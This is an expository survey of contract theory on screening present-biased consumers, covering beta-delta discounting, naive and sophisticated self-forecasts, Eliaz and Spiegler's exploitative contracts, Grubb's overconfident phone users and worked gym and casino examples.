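# Screening naive and sophisticated present-biased agents: wrong forecasts, conflicting preferences and welfare

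## Present bias, self-forecasts and the designer's problem

In contract theory, screening means offering a menu of contracts so that people with different hidden traits choose different ones. In the textbook case, a seller cannot tell keen buyers from lukewarm ones. Since the mid-2000s, economists have applied the same method to buyers whose preferences change between signing and acting, such as people who join a gym and then do not feel like going, or who borrow and then do not feel like repaying. These buyers can differ in two ways that the seller cannot see. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, studied buyers who all undergo the same change in preferences but differ in how well they foresee it. Galperti (2013), in *Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency*, studied buyers who foresee the change correctly but differ in how large it is. Both lines of work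 build on an earlier model of discounting.

### Where the model comes from

Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which each further period of delay shrinks the value of a benefit by the same factor δ (delta), a number at or a little below 1. A person who discounts this way never has a reason to revise a plan merely because time has passed. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that no other way of discounting by distance in time has this property. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will still approve of that division in 1957 only if the relative weight they give the two years has not changed. If it has changed, they will prefer a different division, even when their wants and means turn out as expected.

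A person who does not notice his present bias keeps making plans and dropping them. Strotz called him a spendthrift. A person who does notice can bind his future conduct, even at a cost, or settle for the best plan he will carry out. Strotz himself took his annual salary over twelve months rather than nine, although he noted that this meant giving up interest. He thought people would bind themselves more often if uncertainty about the future did not also make them want to keep their options open.

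The formula now in general use came from Phelps and Pollak's (1968) work on saving across generations, *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*. Under what they called perfect altruism, a generation weighs its own consumption against the next generation's just as it weighs any later generation's consumption against that of the generation after it. Fels and Zeckhauser (2008) quote this definition in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*. Under imperfect altruism, the generation gives its own consumption extra weight. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applied the same formula to a single life by replacing the generations with successive selves of one consumer. Each self controls one period and gives that period extra weight.

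Write xₜ for the utility a person experiences in period t. In period t she maximises

Uₜ = xₜ + β(δxₜ₊₁ + δ²xₜ₊₂ + δ³xₜ₊₃ + …).

β (beta) measures her present bias. It multiplies the value of everything later than now, so β = 1 is exponential discounting and a β below 1 puts extra weight on the present. With Laibson's illustrative values, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the weights on successive periods are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. The first period of delay removes about 40 percent of a benefit's value, and each later period removes 1 percent of what remains. From today, she values a benefit two periods away at 0.99 of the same benefit one period away. When the next period arrives, that ratio drops to 0.594. Her preferences are therefore time-inconsistent, meaning that her earlier and later selves rank the same options differently in the same circumstances.

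Modeling short-run impatience with a low δ implies far more long-run impatience than anyone has. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) give the example of someone who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. Under exponential discounting, her discount factor compounds to 0.99³⁶⁵, or 0.026, over a year, so she would weight today about 40 times as heavily as a day a year from now. A separate β accounts for the short-run impatience and leaves δ close to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin also stress that both parameters apply to utility, not payments. A bill due today usually reduces consumption at some later date, which matters for how prices enter a contract.

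### What people believe about themselves

The formula specifies what a person wants at each moment, but not what she expects to want later. Strotz drew the distinction, but his formal analysis covered only people who foresee the conflict. Most economists did the same for decades, and O'Donoghue and Rabin recall that this was partly because they thought the alternative would predict "crazy" behaviour. In 1999, O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* compared two extremes. Sophisticated people correctly forecast their later preferences and choices, while naive people believe that their later selves will want what they want now.

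O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, introduced β̂ (beta-hat), the value of β that a person expects to have in all future periods. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β and a fully naive one has β̂ = 1. A partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1, so she knows she will be tempted but underestimates how much. Under this definition, she is certain of her incorrect forecast, while under others, including Eliaz and Spiegler's, she is unsure. β̂ affects only her predictions and, through them, the decisions she makes in advance, not what she wants at any moment.

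Suppose a gym visit takes 6 units of effort on the day and brings 8 units of better health later, for a person with δ = 1 and β = 0.5. Ahead of time, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so β scales them equally and the visit looks worthwhile because 8 exceeds 6. On the day, the effort is immediate, so β scales only the benefit. The benefit now counts for 0.5 × 8 = 4, which is less than 6, and she stays at home. The four people below all have β = 0.5 and stay at home, and they differ only in β̂.

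| β̂ | Weight she expects to give the benefit on the day | What she expects to do | Penalty for absence that she thinks would get her there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully naive) | 8 | go | none needed |
| 0.8 (partially naive) | 6.4 | go | none needed |
| 0.7 (partially naive) | 5.6 | stay at home | 0.4 |
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | 4 | stay at home | 2 |

The forecast changes at β̂ = 0.75, where the expected benefit equals the effort. Someone with β̂ = 0.7 therefore predicts her choice correctly even though she is wrong about her bias.

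A commitment device is a contract that makes the later self do what the earlier self wants. The visit is worth 8 − 6 = 2 to a person planning ahead, so the sophisticated person and the person with β̂ = 0.7 will each pay up to 2 for a device that secures it, provided the fee also falls in the future. (If the fee came out of consumption at signing, each would pay at most 1, because β halves the net value of the visit as seen from that moment.) The people with β̂ = 1 and β̂ = 0.8 will pay nothing because they expect to make the visit anyway. O'Donoghue and Rabin remark in *Doing It Now or Later* that only sophisticated people would want to shrink their own choice sets, which is true of the two extremes they compared. When people can be partially naive, demand for commitment depends on whether they foresee their later choice, which they can do without foreseeing the full extent of their bias.

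However, someone who foresees her choice may still pick the wrong device. The person with β̂ = 0.7 thinks that a penalty slightly above 0.4, felt on the day, will get her to the gym, but it takes a penalty of 2. If she signs up to a penalty of 1, she will stay at home and pay it.

Foreseeing her present bias does not give the sophisticated person more willpower, so without a commitment device she misses the visit like everyone else. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that foresight can even do harm when the reward is immediate and the cost comes later, because a person who knows she will give in at the end sees less point in holding out until then and gives in earlier.

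### The two-period contract

Eliaz and Spiegler reduced the designer's problem to two periods. In period 1 the agent signs or refuses a contract, and refusing is worth zero. In period 2 she picks an action a. The contract sets a price p(a) for each action, and a negative price is a reward. A prohibitive price rules an action out, so a contract often leaves only two or three actions available. The agent evaluates outcomes by u(a) − p(a) when she signs, but later chooses the action that maximises v(a) − p(a). Eliaz and Spiegler required only that u and v be continuous, so the difference between them need not come from present bias. For example, a household may care little for a full set of cable channels until it has had them for a month.

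For the gym visit, u(go) = 8 − 6 = 2 and v(go) = 4 − 6 = −2, while staying at home is worth 0 to both selves. The later self will go only if the gym charges at least 2 more for absence than for attendance. Suppose it charges 2 for attending and 4 for staying away. A sophisticated customer is just willing to sign; she then attends, and the gym collects 2. If the gym instead charges a flat fee of 2, she refuses, as she would any flat fee, because she knows she would pay and not attend. A customer with β̂ = 1 or 0.8 signs, expecting to attend and break even, but she stays at home and ends up 2 worse off than if she had never joined.

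"Worse off" here means worse off by the long-run criterion, which evaluates the person's actual later choices using the utility of the self who signs. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2008) adopt this criterion in *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, as does much of this literature, though it is disputed.

These figures count a price in full for both selves, as if paying it reduced consumption on the same day. O'Donoghue and Rabin think it is more natural in most applications to assume that paying reduces consumption later. In that case the later self also discounts the price by half, so the gap between the two prices has to be 4 instead of 2. In the framework, v(go) becomes −4 when measured in money, and nothing else changes.

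The more demanding assumption is that the contract binds. The agent decides whether to take part once, in period 1, and her later self has no right to withdraw, even if she regrets signing. Galperti also assumes that no third party can make an offer in period 2 that undoes the first contract. Both conditions are open to question. Laibson left forced-saving contracts out of his model because tomorrow's self would want to renegotiate them, and because American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the other party's loss.

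### Hidden types and the price of information

The gym usually doesn't know whom it is dealing with, although we have assumed so far that it does. The trait it can't see is called the agent's type. The designer knows how common each type is and offers a menu of contracts, hoping that each type will pick the one meant for it. This requires two kinds of constraint. A type's participation constraint holds if its own contract looks at least as good to it as refusing them all. Its incentive constraint holds if its own contract looks at least as good to it as any contract meant for another type.

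To find the best menu, the designer only needs to compare lists of one contract per type that satisfy the two sets of constraints. This follows from an argument that economists call the revelation principle. Under any menu, each type ends up signing some contract. If the designer instead asked people their type and gave them the contract that type signs, nobody would gain by lying, because everyone could already have chosen any of those contracts from the menu.

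When an agent's tastes change, whether a contract "looks at least as good" to her depends on her forecast of v. The self who signs uses this forecast to predict which action she will take under the contract, and values the contract by that action. The designer's revenue depends on the action she actually takes, given v. The two actions are the same for sophisticated agents but may differ for others, as in the example of the flat gym fee.

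Ordinary price discrimination does not have this complication, and its results are the benchmark. Suppose a seller can make a good of quality q at a cost of q²/2. Half the buyers value each unit of quality at 3 and half value it at 2. If she could tell them apart, she would raise the quality she offers each buyer until the marginal cost, q, equalled that buyer's value for a unit of quality. High-valuation buyers would get quality 3 at a price of 9, low-valuation buyers would get quality 2 at a price of 4, and neither would keep any surplus. The seller would earn a profit of 4.5 on each high-valuation buyer and 2 on each low-valuation buyer.

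This pair of offers fails when the seller cannot tell the buyers apart. A high-valuation buyer gets a surplus of 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 from the low contract and nothing from her own, so the seller has to cut the high price from 9 to 7 to keep her from switching. That surplus of 2 is an information rent, the surplus a designer must leave one type so that it does not choose another type's contract.

The seller can shrink the rent by making the low contract less attractive. If the low quality is q and its price is 2q, a high-valuation buyer would gain 3q − 2q = q by taking it, so the rent is q. Each unit of quality the seller removes from the low contract saves her one unit of rent on every high-valuation buyer. She also loses the profit on that quality from every low-valuation buyer, which is 2 − q at the margin and so close to zero when she starts cutting from 2. With equal numbers of each type, the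 gain and the loss balance at q = 1. The best menu then offers quality 3 at a price of 8 and quality 1 at a price of 2. Her average profit per buyer is 2.5, compared with 2.25 if she had left the low quality at 2 and paid the larger rent, and 3.25 if she could have told the two types apart. She cuts the low quality further as the share of high-valuation buyers rises, and once they make up two-thirds of the market she stops serving low-valuation buyers.

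High-valuation buyers thus get the efficient quality and keep a rent, while low-valuation buyers get no rent and only their contract is distorted. Distorting the high contract as well would only waste surplus, since low-valuation buyers would not choose it anyway. At a price of 8, it would leave such a buyer with 2 × 3 − 8 = −2. Economists call this result "no distortion at the top". Galperti cites Mussa and Rosen's 1978 model as an early case, but found that the result can fail when the hidden trait is the strength of a buyer's time inconsistency, because the more inconsistent type may then also want the less inconsistent type's contract.

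## Wrong forecasts and conflicting preferences are separate departures

Economists use "dynamic inconsistency" to mean both a conflict between earlier and later selves and a plan that a person makes but does not carry out. The naive gym member who plans to go but stays at home is an example of both. But a person can have conflicting selves and still carry out her plans. She can also lose money through a wrong forecast even when her selves agree and she does what she planned.

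### Three customers at one gym

In the earlier example, the visit is worth 2 to the self who signs and −2 to the self who has to go. The sophisticated customer and the fully naive customer both have these conflicting selves. The sophisticated customer makes realistic plans and keeps them, and she will pay for a smaller menu that leaves her no choice but to attend. The fully naive customer plans to go but doesn't, and she will not pay to give up the option of staying at home.

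A third customer has no conflicting preferences. A visit is worth 2 to her on good days, when she has energy, and −2 on bad days, when she is exhausted, and her earlier self agrees with both valuations. She plans to go on good days and stay at home on bad ones, and she does. However, she expects a good day with probability 0.75, when the true probability is 0.25, so she will pay up to 1.5 for access that is worth 0.5 on average. Like the naive customer, she will not pay to give up the option of staying at home, but she has a good reason, because she should stay at home on bad days.

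*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models lending to this third agent. The borrower draws a new discount factor each period and overestimates the chance of a patient one. An impatient period does not prove him wrong, because he always thought it possible, whereas a naive present-biased person keeps having preferences that he had ruled out. If the borrower becomes certain that he will be patient, he has the beliefs and preferences of the fully naive agent. Unless he is certain, he has only one self whose preferences could count in judging his welfare, but whose probabilities to use remains an open question.

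A gym cannot tell from an absence whether a customer is naive or sophisticated. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) includes a two-period example in which both types of agent make the same poor choice for different reasons. However, the two types differ in the contracts they will sign.

### Four combinations of preferences and beliefs

Eliaz and Spiegler depart from standard contract theory in two ways, giving the agent conflicting preferences and letting her forecast differ from the designer's. Near the end of their paper, they remove each departure in turn.

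Write θ (theta) for the probability that the agent, when she signs, assigns to her tastes still being u in period 2. She gives the remaining 1 − θ to their having become v. A fully sophisticated agent has θ = 0 and a fully naive one θ = 1. Under a given contract, let aᵤ be the action she would choose with tastes u and aᵥ the action she would choose with tastes v, at prices pᵤ and pᵥ. If her preferences conflict, the contract is worth

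θ[u(aᵤ) − pᵤ] + (1 − θ)[u(aᵥ) − pᵥ]

to her at signing. She uses v to predict the second action and u to value it. If her preferences are consistent, she values each action by the tastes she will have when she takes it:

θ[u(aᵤ) − pᵤ] + (1 − θ)[v(aᵥ) − pᵥ].

The designer's forecast affects his expected profit but appears in neither formula. Let c(a) be the cost of providing action a. Under a common prior, the designer and agent assign the same probabilities to her later tastes, and he expects to earn θ[pᵤ − c(aᵤ)] + (1 − θ)[pᵥ − c(aᵥ)]. In Eliaz and Spiegler's main model, the designer is certain that her tastes will be v, so he expects to earn pᵥ − c(aᵥ). They call aᵥ the real action and aᵤ the imaginary action.

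Differing priors need some justification, because a customer who thought the firm knew better would revise her forecast after seeing what it offered. Eliaz and Spiegler assume that she either does not know about the firm's better information or believes that it does not apply to her. The firm has marketing experts and has watched many customers change.

| Preferences | Priors | What the signing agent counts if tastes become v | Best menu when the designer cannot see θ |
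|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | Common | u(aᵥ) − pᵥ | One rigid contract for everybody |
| Conflicting | Differing | u(aᵥ) − pᵥ | A rigid contract for low θ and, where they pay, exploitative ones for high θ; nobody excluded |
| Consistent | Differing | v(aᵥ) − pᵥ | Bets on future tastes, with some types possibly excluded |
| Consistent | Common | v(aᵥ) − pᵥ | One contract for many forms of u and v; a menu for others |

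A contract is exploitative here if it charges more for the real action than that action is worth to the self who signed, so that pᵥ exceeds u(aᵥ).

### Why correct forecasts leave nothing to screen

The first row of the table is the most important because it keeps the conflict between selves and removes only the wrong forecast. Let S be the maximum of u(a) − c(a), let a* be an action that attains it, and suppose S is positive. Consider any contract that a person of type θ is willing to sign.

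1. Her participation constraint requires θ[u(aᵤ) − pᵤ] + (1 − θ)[u(aᵥ) − pᵥ] ≥ 0. Moving the prices to one side gives θpᵤ + (1 − θ)pᵥ ≤ θu(aᵤ) + (1 − θ)u(aᵥ).
2. Because the designer uses the same θ, the left-hand side is his expected revenue. Subtracting expected cost from both sides shows that his profit is at most θ[u(aᵤ) − c(aᵤ)] + (1 − θ)[u(aᵥ) − c(aᵥ)].
3. Neither bracket can exceed S, so their weighted average cannot either. No contract earns more than S from any type.
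4. Now let the designer offer a* alone, at the price u(a*). Both possible later selves take a*, having nothing else to choose. The contract is worth u(a*) − u(a*) = 0 to every type, so every type is willing to sign, and the designer earns S.

One contract therefore reaches the ceiling for every type. A designer who could observe θ would offer the same contract, so he does not need a menu and pays no information rent. He also does not exploit anyone, because the price equals what the action is worth to the self who signed. If a* is the only action that attains S, he has no other way to do equally well with a person who is unsure of her later tastes. Both brackets must equal S, so both later selves must take a*, and they pay the same price because they take the same action.

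These steps do not depend on the form of v. Gym customers with β of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 who all forecast correctly would each accept compulsory attendance at a price of 2, and the gym would not need to know any customer's β.

Under a common prior, the gym earns less from a contract that lets the customer stay away than from compulsory attendance. Suppose the gym's costs are zero and it charges a customer with θ = 0.75 a price of 1 if she attends and 3 if she stays away. If her tastes stay the same, she attends and gains 1. If they change, attending would give her later self −2 − 1 = −3, the same as staying away and paying 3, so a slightly lower price for absence would make her stay away. She values the contract at 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so she is just willing to sign it. If her forecast is right, the gym collects 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 on average, compared with 2 from compulsory attendance.

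### What the designer gains from a wrong forecast

If the gym is instead right that her tastes will change, the same contract brings in 3 every time. Step 2 of the proof has failed, because the designer's revenue is now pᵥ alone. Her participation constraint then allows any price up to

pᵥ = u(aᵥ) + [θ/(1 − θ)] × [u(aᵤ) − pᵤ].

The final term is an overcharge on the real action. The agent accepts it in return for a bargain on the imaginary action, which the designer never expects to provide. In effect, she and the designer are betting on her future tastes. In *Speculative Contracts*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2005) proposed viewing contracts whose terms depend on the agent's action as such bets, and not only as ways to motivate effort.

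If a court could observe tastes, both sides would want to raise the stakes without limit. But a court can observe only what the customer does, which limits the size of the bet. With the new tastes, she will stay away only if absence costs at most 2 more than attendance. If the gap were any larger, she would attend to pay the lower price.

The gym profits from the disagreement, but it profits less the closer her forecast is to the truth. Let r be the true probability that her tastes stay the same. The contract earns 3 − 2r on average, which is more than the 2 from compulsory attendance only when r is below 0.5. Eliaz and Spiegler likewise expect less speculation when customers have a real chance of taking the imaginary action.

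Such a bet does not require conflicting preferences. If the agent's preferences are consistent, a contract exploits her when pᵥ exceeds v(aᵥ), and the designer can still offer a bargain in an event that he thinks will not happen. But he can no longer offer a rigid contract that leaves every type with exactly zero, because compulsion now hurts the agent whenever her tastes turn out to be v, and types differ in how likely they think that is.

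To see how this can exclude people, suppose that half the gym's customers have θ = 0.75 and half have θ = 0.25, while the gym is certain that everybody's tastes will be v. With conflicting preferences, the gym sells the first group the contract with prices of 1 and 3, and sells the second group compulsory attendance for a price of 2. Neither group gains by switching to the other's contract, and the gym earns an average of 2.5 per customer.

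With consistent preferences, compulsory attendance is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1 to a customer with θ = 0.25, so the gym would have to pay her to accept it. The most it can earn from her is 1, by charging her 1 for absence and paying her 1 for attendance. But a customer with θ = 0.75 values that contract at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2, so the gym would have to leave her the same surplus on her own contract. Averaged over both groups, the gym would then earn 1, whereas it earns 1.5 by serving only the θ = 0.75 group. A smaller bet with the θ = 0.25 group does not help, because for every unit the gym earns from one of them, it must leave 2 units of surplus to a θ = 0.75 customer. The gym therefore turns away the θ = 0.25 customers, whose forecasts are closer to the truth.

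### Optimists and overconfident phone users

Two models fully cover the case in which agents have consistent preferences but wrong probabilities. The first, *Consumer optimism and price discrimination* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2008), has a monopolist whose customers give too much weight to circumstances in which trade would be very valuable. The monopolist cannot observe how optimistic each customer is, so it sorts them with a menu of tariffs whose per-unit prices vary with use. Eliaz and Spiegler find that the difference in priors changes both the form of price discrimination and the inefficiency that remains once demand is known.

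Grubb (2009), in *Selling to Overconfident Consumers*, points out that customers in that model end up with either high or low demand. They can be wrong about their average demand, but with only two outcomes the model cannot describe someone who is too sure that their demand will be moderate. Grubb studied that error, mainly in mobile phone plans.

In his opening example, a minute of calls costs the firm 5 cents, and serving each customer costs another $50. Customers value a minute at 45 cents until they have talked enough, and further minutes at nothing. A third of them will want 100 minutes, a third 400 and a third 700. If customers know these odds, a monopolist charges 5 cents a minute plus a fixed fee of $160, which takes their whole surplus and leaves a profit of $110 per customer. If every customer is instead certain of wanting 400 minutes, the monopolist charges $180 for the first 400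 minutes and 45 cents for each extra minute. Its profit rises to $155 per customer, and customers lose $45 on average.

The extra $45 comes from two blocks of minutes. Customers are sure they will use all of minutes 100 to 400, so when the firm cuts the price of those minutes from 5 cents to zero, they expect to save $15 and accept a fee that is $15 higher. Only two-thirds of them will use those minutes, so the cut costs the firm an average of $10 per customer, leaving a net gain of $5. Customers don't expect to use minutes 400 to 700, so they ignore a price rise from 5 to 45 cents on those minutes. A third of them do use those minutes, and the rise brings in an average of $40 per customer.

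None of these people has a self-control problem. A customer who turns out to need 700 minutes and pays 45 cents for each of the last 300 makes a choice that her earlier self would have approved in that case. Grubb calls the source of the firm's gain "fictional surplus", the difference between the utility that customers expect from a contract and the utility that the firm expects them to get. The firm's best tariff maximises true surplus plus fictional surplus, here $110 plus $45. If the firm and its customers share a common prior, fictional surplus is zero and the firm goes back to pricing at marginal cost.

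Wrong beliefs can also benefit the person who holds them. In other numerical examples of Grubb's, customers estimate their average demand correctly but underestimate how much a contract will be worth to them if demand turns out unusually high or low. The monopolist cannot charge in advance for value that they do not foresee. It has to wait until they know their demand, and by then their private information lets them keep a rent. These customers are better off than they would be with correct beliefs, and the monopolist would prefer them to lose their overconfidence.

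Grubb also lets customers with correct beliefs and overconfident ones choose from the same menu. When the overconfident undervalue the contract in this way and do not overestimate their average demand, customers with correct beliefs correspond to the high-valuation buyers in the textbook model. They pay marginal cost per minute, provided their tariff does not tempt the overconfident. The monopolist distorts the overconfident customers' tariff further to make it less attractive to customers with correct beliefs. If half the customers have correct beliefs, the gap between price and marginal cost in that tariff is twice what it would be if all were overconfident, at every level of demand except where the price has already reached zero. Uthemann (2017), in *Competitive Screening of Customers with Non-Common Priors*, finds that two competing firms can also sort customers by their beliefs.

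### When hidden preferences do cause screening

Hidden preferences, like hidden beliefs, can cause screening. A seller screens the textbook buyers of high and low quality even though they forecast correctly and differ only in what they want. In the present-biased setting, one rigid contract serves everyone who forecasts correctly because the designer knows u, and u is the same in all circumstances.

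The last row of the table shows how much depends on the form of preferences. With consistent preferences and a common prior, Eliaz and Spiegler state without proof that one contract is optimal for a large class of u and v. The designer can offer the best action for each set of tastes, at a price equal to its worth under those tastes. Everyone then expects a net payoff of zero, whatever their θ, and the designer takes all the surplus. This contract is optimal as long as neither later self wants the option meant for the other, which is true when each option is worth at least as much under its own tastes as under the other's. In the gym example, the contract is a charge of 2 per visit.

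The condition fails when one set of tastes means stronger demand for everything, as with a phone user who may turn out to want more of every service. If her demand is stronger, she can choose the option meant for weaker demand and keep a surplus. People who know they are more likely to have strong demand therefore expect more from the same contract, which gives the designer a reason to discriminate between them and others. Such a common-prior model can generate a phone tariff with included minutes and steep charges beyond them, so Grubb needed evidence to decide between this explanation and overconfidence. He used 32,852 monthly bills from 2,332 student accounts between 2002 and 2005. For any given level of use, customers on plans with large allowances were more likely to exceed that level than customers on plans with small ones. Given the tariffs on offer, overconfidence can produce that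 pattern but the common-prior model cannot. This is good evidence against the common-prior explanation in one market, but it does not show that every such tariff is designed around wrong beliefs.

Conflicting preferences are a further reason to screen when circumstances vary. In *Behavioral Contract Theory*, Kőszegi (2014) observes that present-biased people want contracts that constrain their later behaviour, but also know that they will later learn something about what they ought to do. A rigid contract would constrain them but prevent them from acting on what they learn.

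Suppose the gym visit takes 6 units of effort when the customer is well and 9 when she is ill, each happens half the time, and the gym cannot check which is true. The benefit is still 8, so the signing self wants to go when well, for a gain of 2, and stay at home when ill, because going would leave her worse off by 1. One customer has β = 0.5 and another has β = 1, and both forecast correctly. The customer with β = 0.5 needs a penalty for absence of at least 2 to make her go when well. The customer with β = 1 needs no penalty, and any penalty above 1 makes her go even when she is ill.

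If the gym could tell the two customers apart, it would offer the first free attendance with a charge of 2 for absence, and the second a flat fee of 1. It would collect 1 on average from each. But the second customer can take the first customer's contract, attend every time, and gain 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average. Although nobody in this example has a wrong belief, the gym must either leave her that gain as an information rent or change the first customer's contract. It could, for instance, make attendance compulsory at a price of 0.5. This removes the rent because the contract gives neither customer any net gain, but the present-biased customer then has to attend when she is ill.

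### Three ways to be partially naive

The literature uses three measures for cases between full naivety and full sophistication. O'Donoghue and Rabin's β̂ describes a person who is certain about her future bias but underestimates it. Eliaz and Spiegler's θ describes a person who is unsure whether her tastes will change but knows exactly what they would change into. Eliaz and Spiegler contrast both with a third definition, from a 2003 paper by Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in which a person is certain that her later utility will be some function w between u and v, so she knows that her tastes will change but misjudges how much.

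In the gym example, β̂ is a special case of w. If a person has β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.7, the visit is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4 to the later self she expects. That value is 40 percent of the way from v(go) = −2 to u(go) = 2, so she has the same w as someone who mixes u and v with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A person with θ = 0.4 uses 0.4 and 0.6 as probabilities instead and behaves quite differently.

| Person | What she expects to do without a penalty | Most she would pay for open access | Extra she would pay for compulsory attendance | Penalty she thinks would always get her there |
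|---|---|---|---|---|
| β̂ = 0.7 | Stay at home | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| θ = 0.4 | Go with probability 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| β̂ = 0.8 | Go | 2 | 0 | None needed |
| θ = 0.6 | Go with probability 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |

The people with θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6 know v, so unlike the person with β̂ = 0.7, they cannot choose a penalty that is too weak. They are wrong only about how often they will need it.

Grubb notes that projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble today's, is equivalent to overestimating the probability that tastes will stay exactly as they are. For a fixed action, the two definitions match exactly, because θu(a) + (1 − θ)v(a) is the same number whether θ is a probability or a weight in w. They differ when the person will choose later, because she predicts a single choice if θ is a weight in w, but one choice for each set of tastes if θ is a probability.

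Eliaz and Spiegler preferred θ partly because it separates how wrong a person is from how much her tastes change. It also makes the value of any contract linear in her type. In the table, willingness to pay for open access rises by 0.2 for each 0.1 increase in θ, but jumps from 0 to 2 when β̂ passes 0.75. Standard screening methods rely on the kind of regularity θ provides, so using θ as the hidden trait let Eliaz and Spiegler apply them to a continuum of more and less naive customers.

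## Screening people by how well they forecast themselves

In Eliaz and Spiegler's main model, the firm knows that every customer's tastes will change from u to v. Customers differ only in θ, the probability they assign to their tastes staying the same, and the firm cannot observe θ. All customers who sign a given contract behave alike afterward, but they disagree beforehand about what it is worth, and the firm uses that disagreement to sort them.

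### A casino with two kinds of guest

Eliaz and Spiegler introduce the model with the example of a hotel casino. On arrival, a guest wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6 to do so. After that first game, she would pay up to $5 for each of ten more. Some guests are fully sophisticated (θ = 0) and the rest are fully naive (θ = 1). The casino offers a standard price of $6 a game, and a promotion with the first game free and ten more for $49.99.

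A naive guest expects to play once under either offer, so she picks the free game. After playing it, she values ten more games at $50 and buys them. She therefore plays eleven games (her real action) instead of the one she expected (her imaginary action). A sophisticated guest knows the promotion would lead her to do the same, paying $49.99 for an evening worth $6. She chooses the standard fare because each extra game then costs a dollar more than her later self will be willing to pay, and she stops after one.

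The casino loses nothing by being unable to tell its customers apart. Its promotion has one price for a single game and another for eleven, and each type of guest looks at only one of them. The casino can therefore make the single game cheaper without tempting the sophisticated guest, who knows she would not stop there, and raise the price of eleven games without putting off the naive guest. The textbook seller of high and low quality does lose, because each contract has only one price and both types of buyer look at it.

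The casino doesn't need to make the first game free. The naive guest expects to gain nothing from the standard fare, so a first game at $5.99 would also attract her, and the casino would then collect $55.98 from her. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, prove the general result for a market with only these two extreme types. Whatever the share of each type, the monopolist gets the outcome it would have chosen for each if it could tell them apart. The fully naive take the action that maximises v(a) − c(a), and they pay v for that action plus the largest value of u − v over all actions. If both selves value the first game at $6, the casino can collect at most $56 from her under this formula.

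### Four constraints

People between the two extremes weigh both prices by θ, so the firm can no longer sort them without cost. Let F(θ) be the share of people whose type is at most θ, and f(θ) the density. A contract again reduces to an imaginary action aᵤ at price pᵤ and a real action aᵥ at price pᵥ, with prohibitive prices on all other actions. The firm earns pᵥ − c(aᵥ) from each person who signs. The contract meant for type θ must satisfy four constraints.

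1. Participation: θ[u(aᵤ) − pᵤ] + (1 − θ)[u(aᵥ) − pᵥ] ≥ 0.
2. Incentive: no other contract on the menu gives type θ a higher value of the same expression.
3. Choice under the old tastes: u(aᵤ) − pᵤ ≥ u(aᵥ) − pᵥ.
4. Choice under the new tastes: v(aᵥ) − pᵥ ≥ v(aᵤ) − pᵤ.

The two choice constraints are needed because a person values a contract by the actions she thinks she might take under it. The choice constraint under the new tastes also limits how much the firm can charge. If pᵥ exceeded pᵤ by more than v(aᵥ) − v(aᵤ), the later self would switch to the imaginary action aᵤ, and the firm would collect only pᵤ.

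The firm can always offer the rigid contract, called the commitment contract from here on. This contract earns the firm S, the largest value of u(a) − c(a), from anyone who takes it, and it is worth zero to every type.

Eliaz and Spiegler's first proposition is that people below a single cut-off, θ₀, take the commitment contract, while people above it take exploitative ones. Anyone who accepts an exploitative contract must expect the gain from the imaginary action to make up for the overcharge on the real one. A more naive person gives more weight to that gain and less to the overcharge. An exploitative contract that attracts one type is therefore even more attractive to every more naive type, while the commitment contract still offers all of them zero.

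### Choosing the imaginary action

The firm never expects to provide the imaginary action, so the cost of providing it is irrelevant. What matters is how high a price for the real action it will support. Suppose the firm wants the signing self to expect a gain of g from the imaginary action, so that pᵤ = u(aᵤ) − g. Putting this into the choice constraint under the new tastes gives

pᵥ ≤ v(aᵥ) + [u(aᵤ) − v(aᵤ)] − g.

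For any g, the ceiling on pᵥ is highest when aᵤ maximises u − v. The best bait is therefore the action whose value falls the most (or rises the least) when tastes change, and it is the same for every exploitative contract. Let Δ be the maximum of u − v. In the gym example, the best bait is attendance and Δ = 2 − (−2) = 4.

The size of the bet is the difference between what the signing self gets if she is right about her tastes and what she gets if the firm is right. Eliaz and Spiegler call it the speculative surplus:

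q = [u(aᵤ) − pᵤ] − [u(aᵥ) − pᵥ].

When pᵥ is at its ceiling, the prices cancel out and q = Δ + v(aᵥ) − u(aᵥ). A contract is then worth u(aᵥ) − pᵥ + θq to a person of type θ. If the firm could see θ, it would charge her u(aᵥ) + θq, and she would expect no net gain. In the gym example, where the real action is to stay at home, q is 4, and a customer with θ = 0.75 would pay 3, the same price as before.

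### What a bet costs the firm elsewhere

When θ is hidden, someone slightly more naive can take the same contract. If her type is higher by ε, she values the contract at εq more than the person it was meant for. The firm has to leave her at least that much on her own contract, and the type above her more again. Adding up these steps from the cut-off gives the information rent of type θ:

rent(θ) = ∫ q(x) dx, taken from θ₀ to θ.

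A bet of size q with people of type θ therefore brings in θq from each of them, and there are f(θ) of them. It also adds q to the rent of everyone more naive, and there are 1 − F(θ) of those. Per person of type θ, the net gain is ψ(θ)q, where

ψ(θ) = θ − [1 − F(θ)]/f(θ).

Economists call ψ (psi) the virtual type. The textbook seller weighed the same two things when she chose the low quality. Eliaz and Spiegler assume that f/(1 − F) rises with θ, so ψ rises too. If θ is uniform between 0 and 1, then ψ(θ) = 2θ − 1, and any bet with a person whose θ is below ½ costs the firm more in rents than it brings in.

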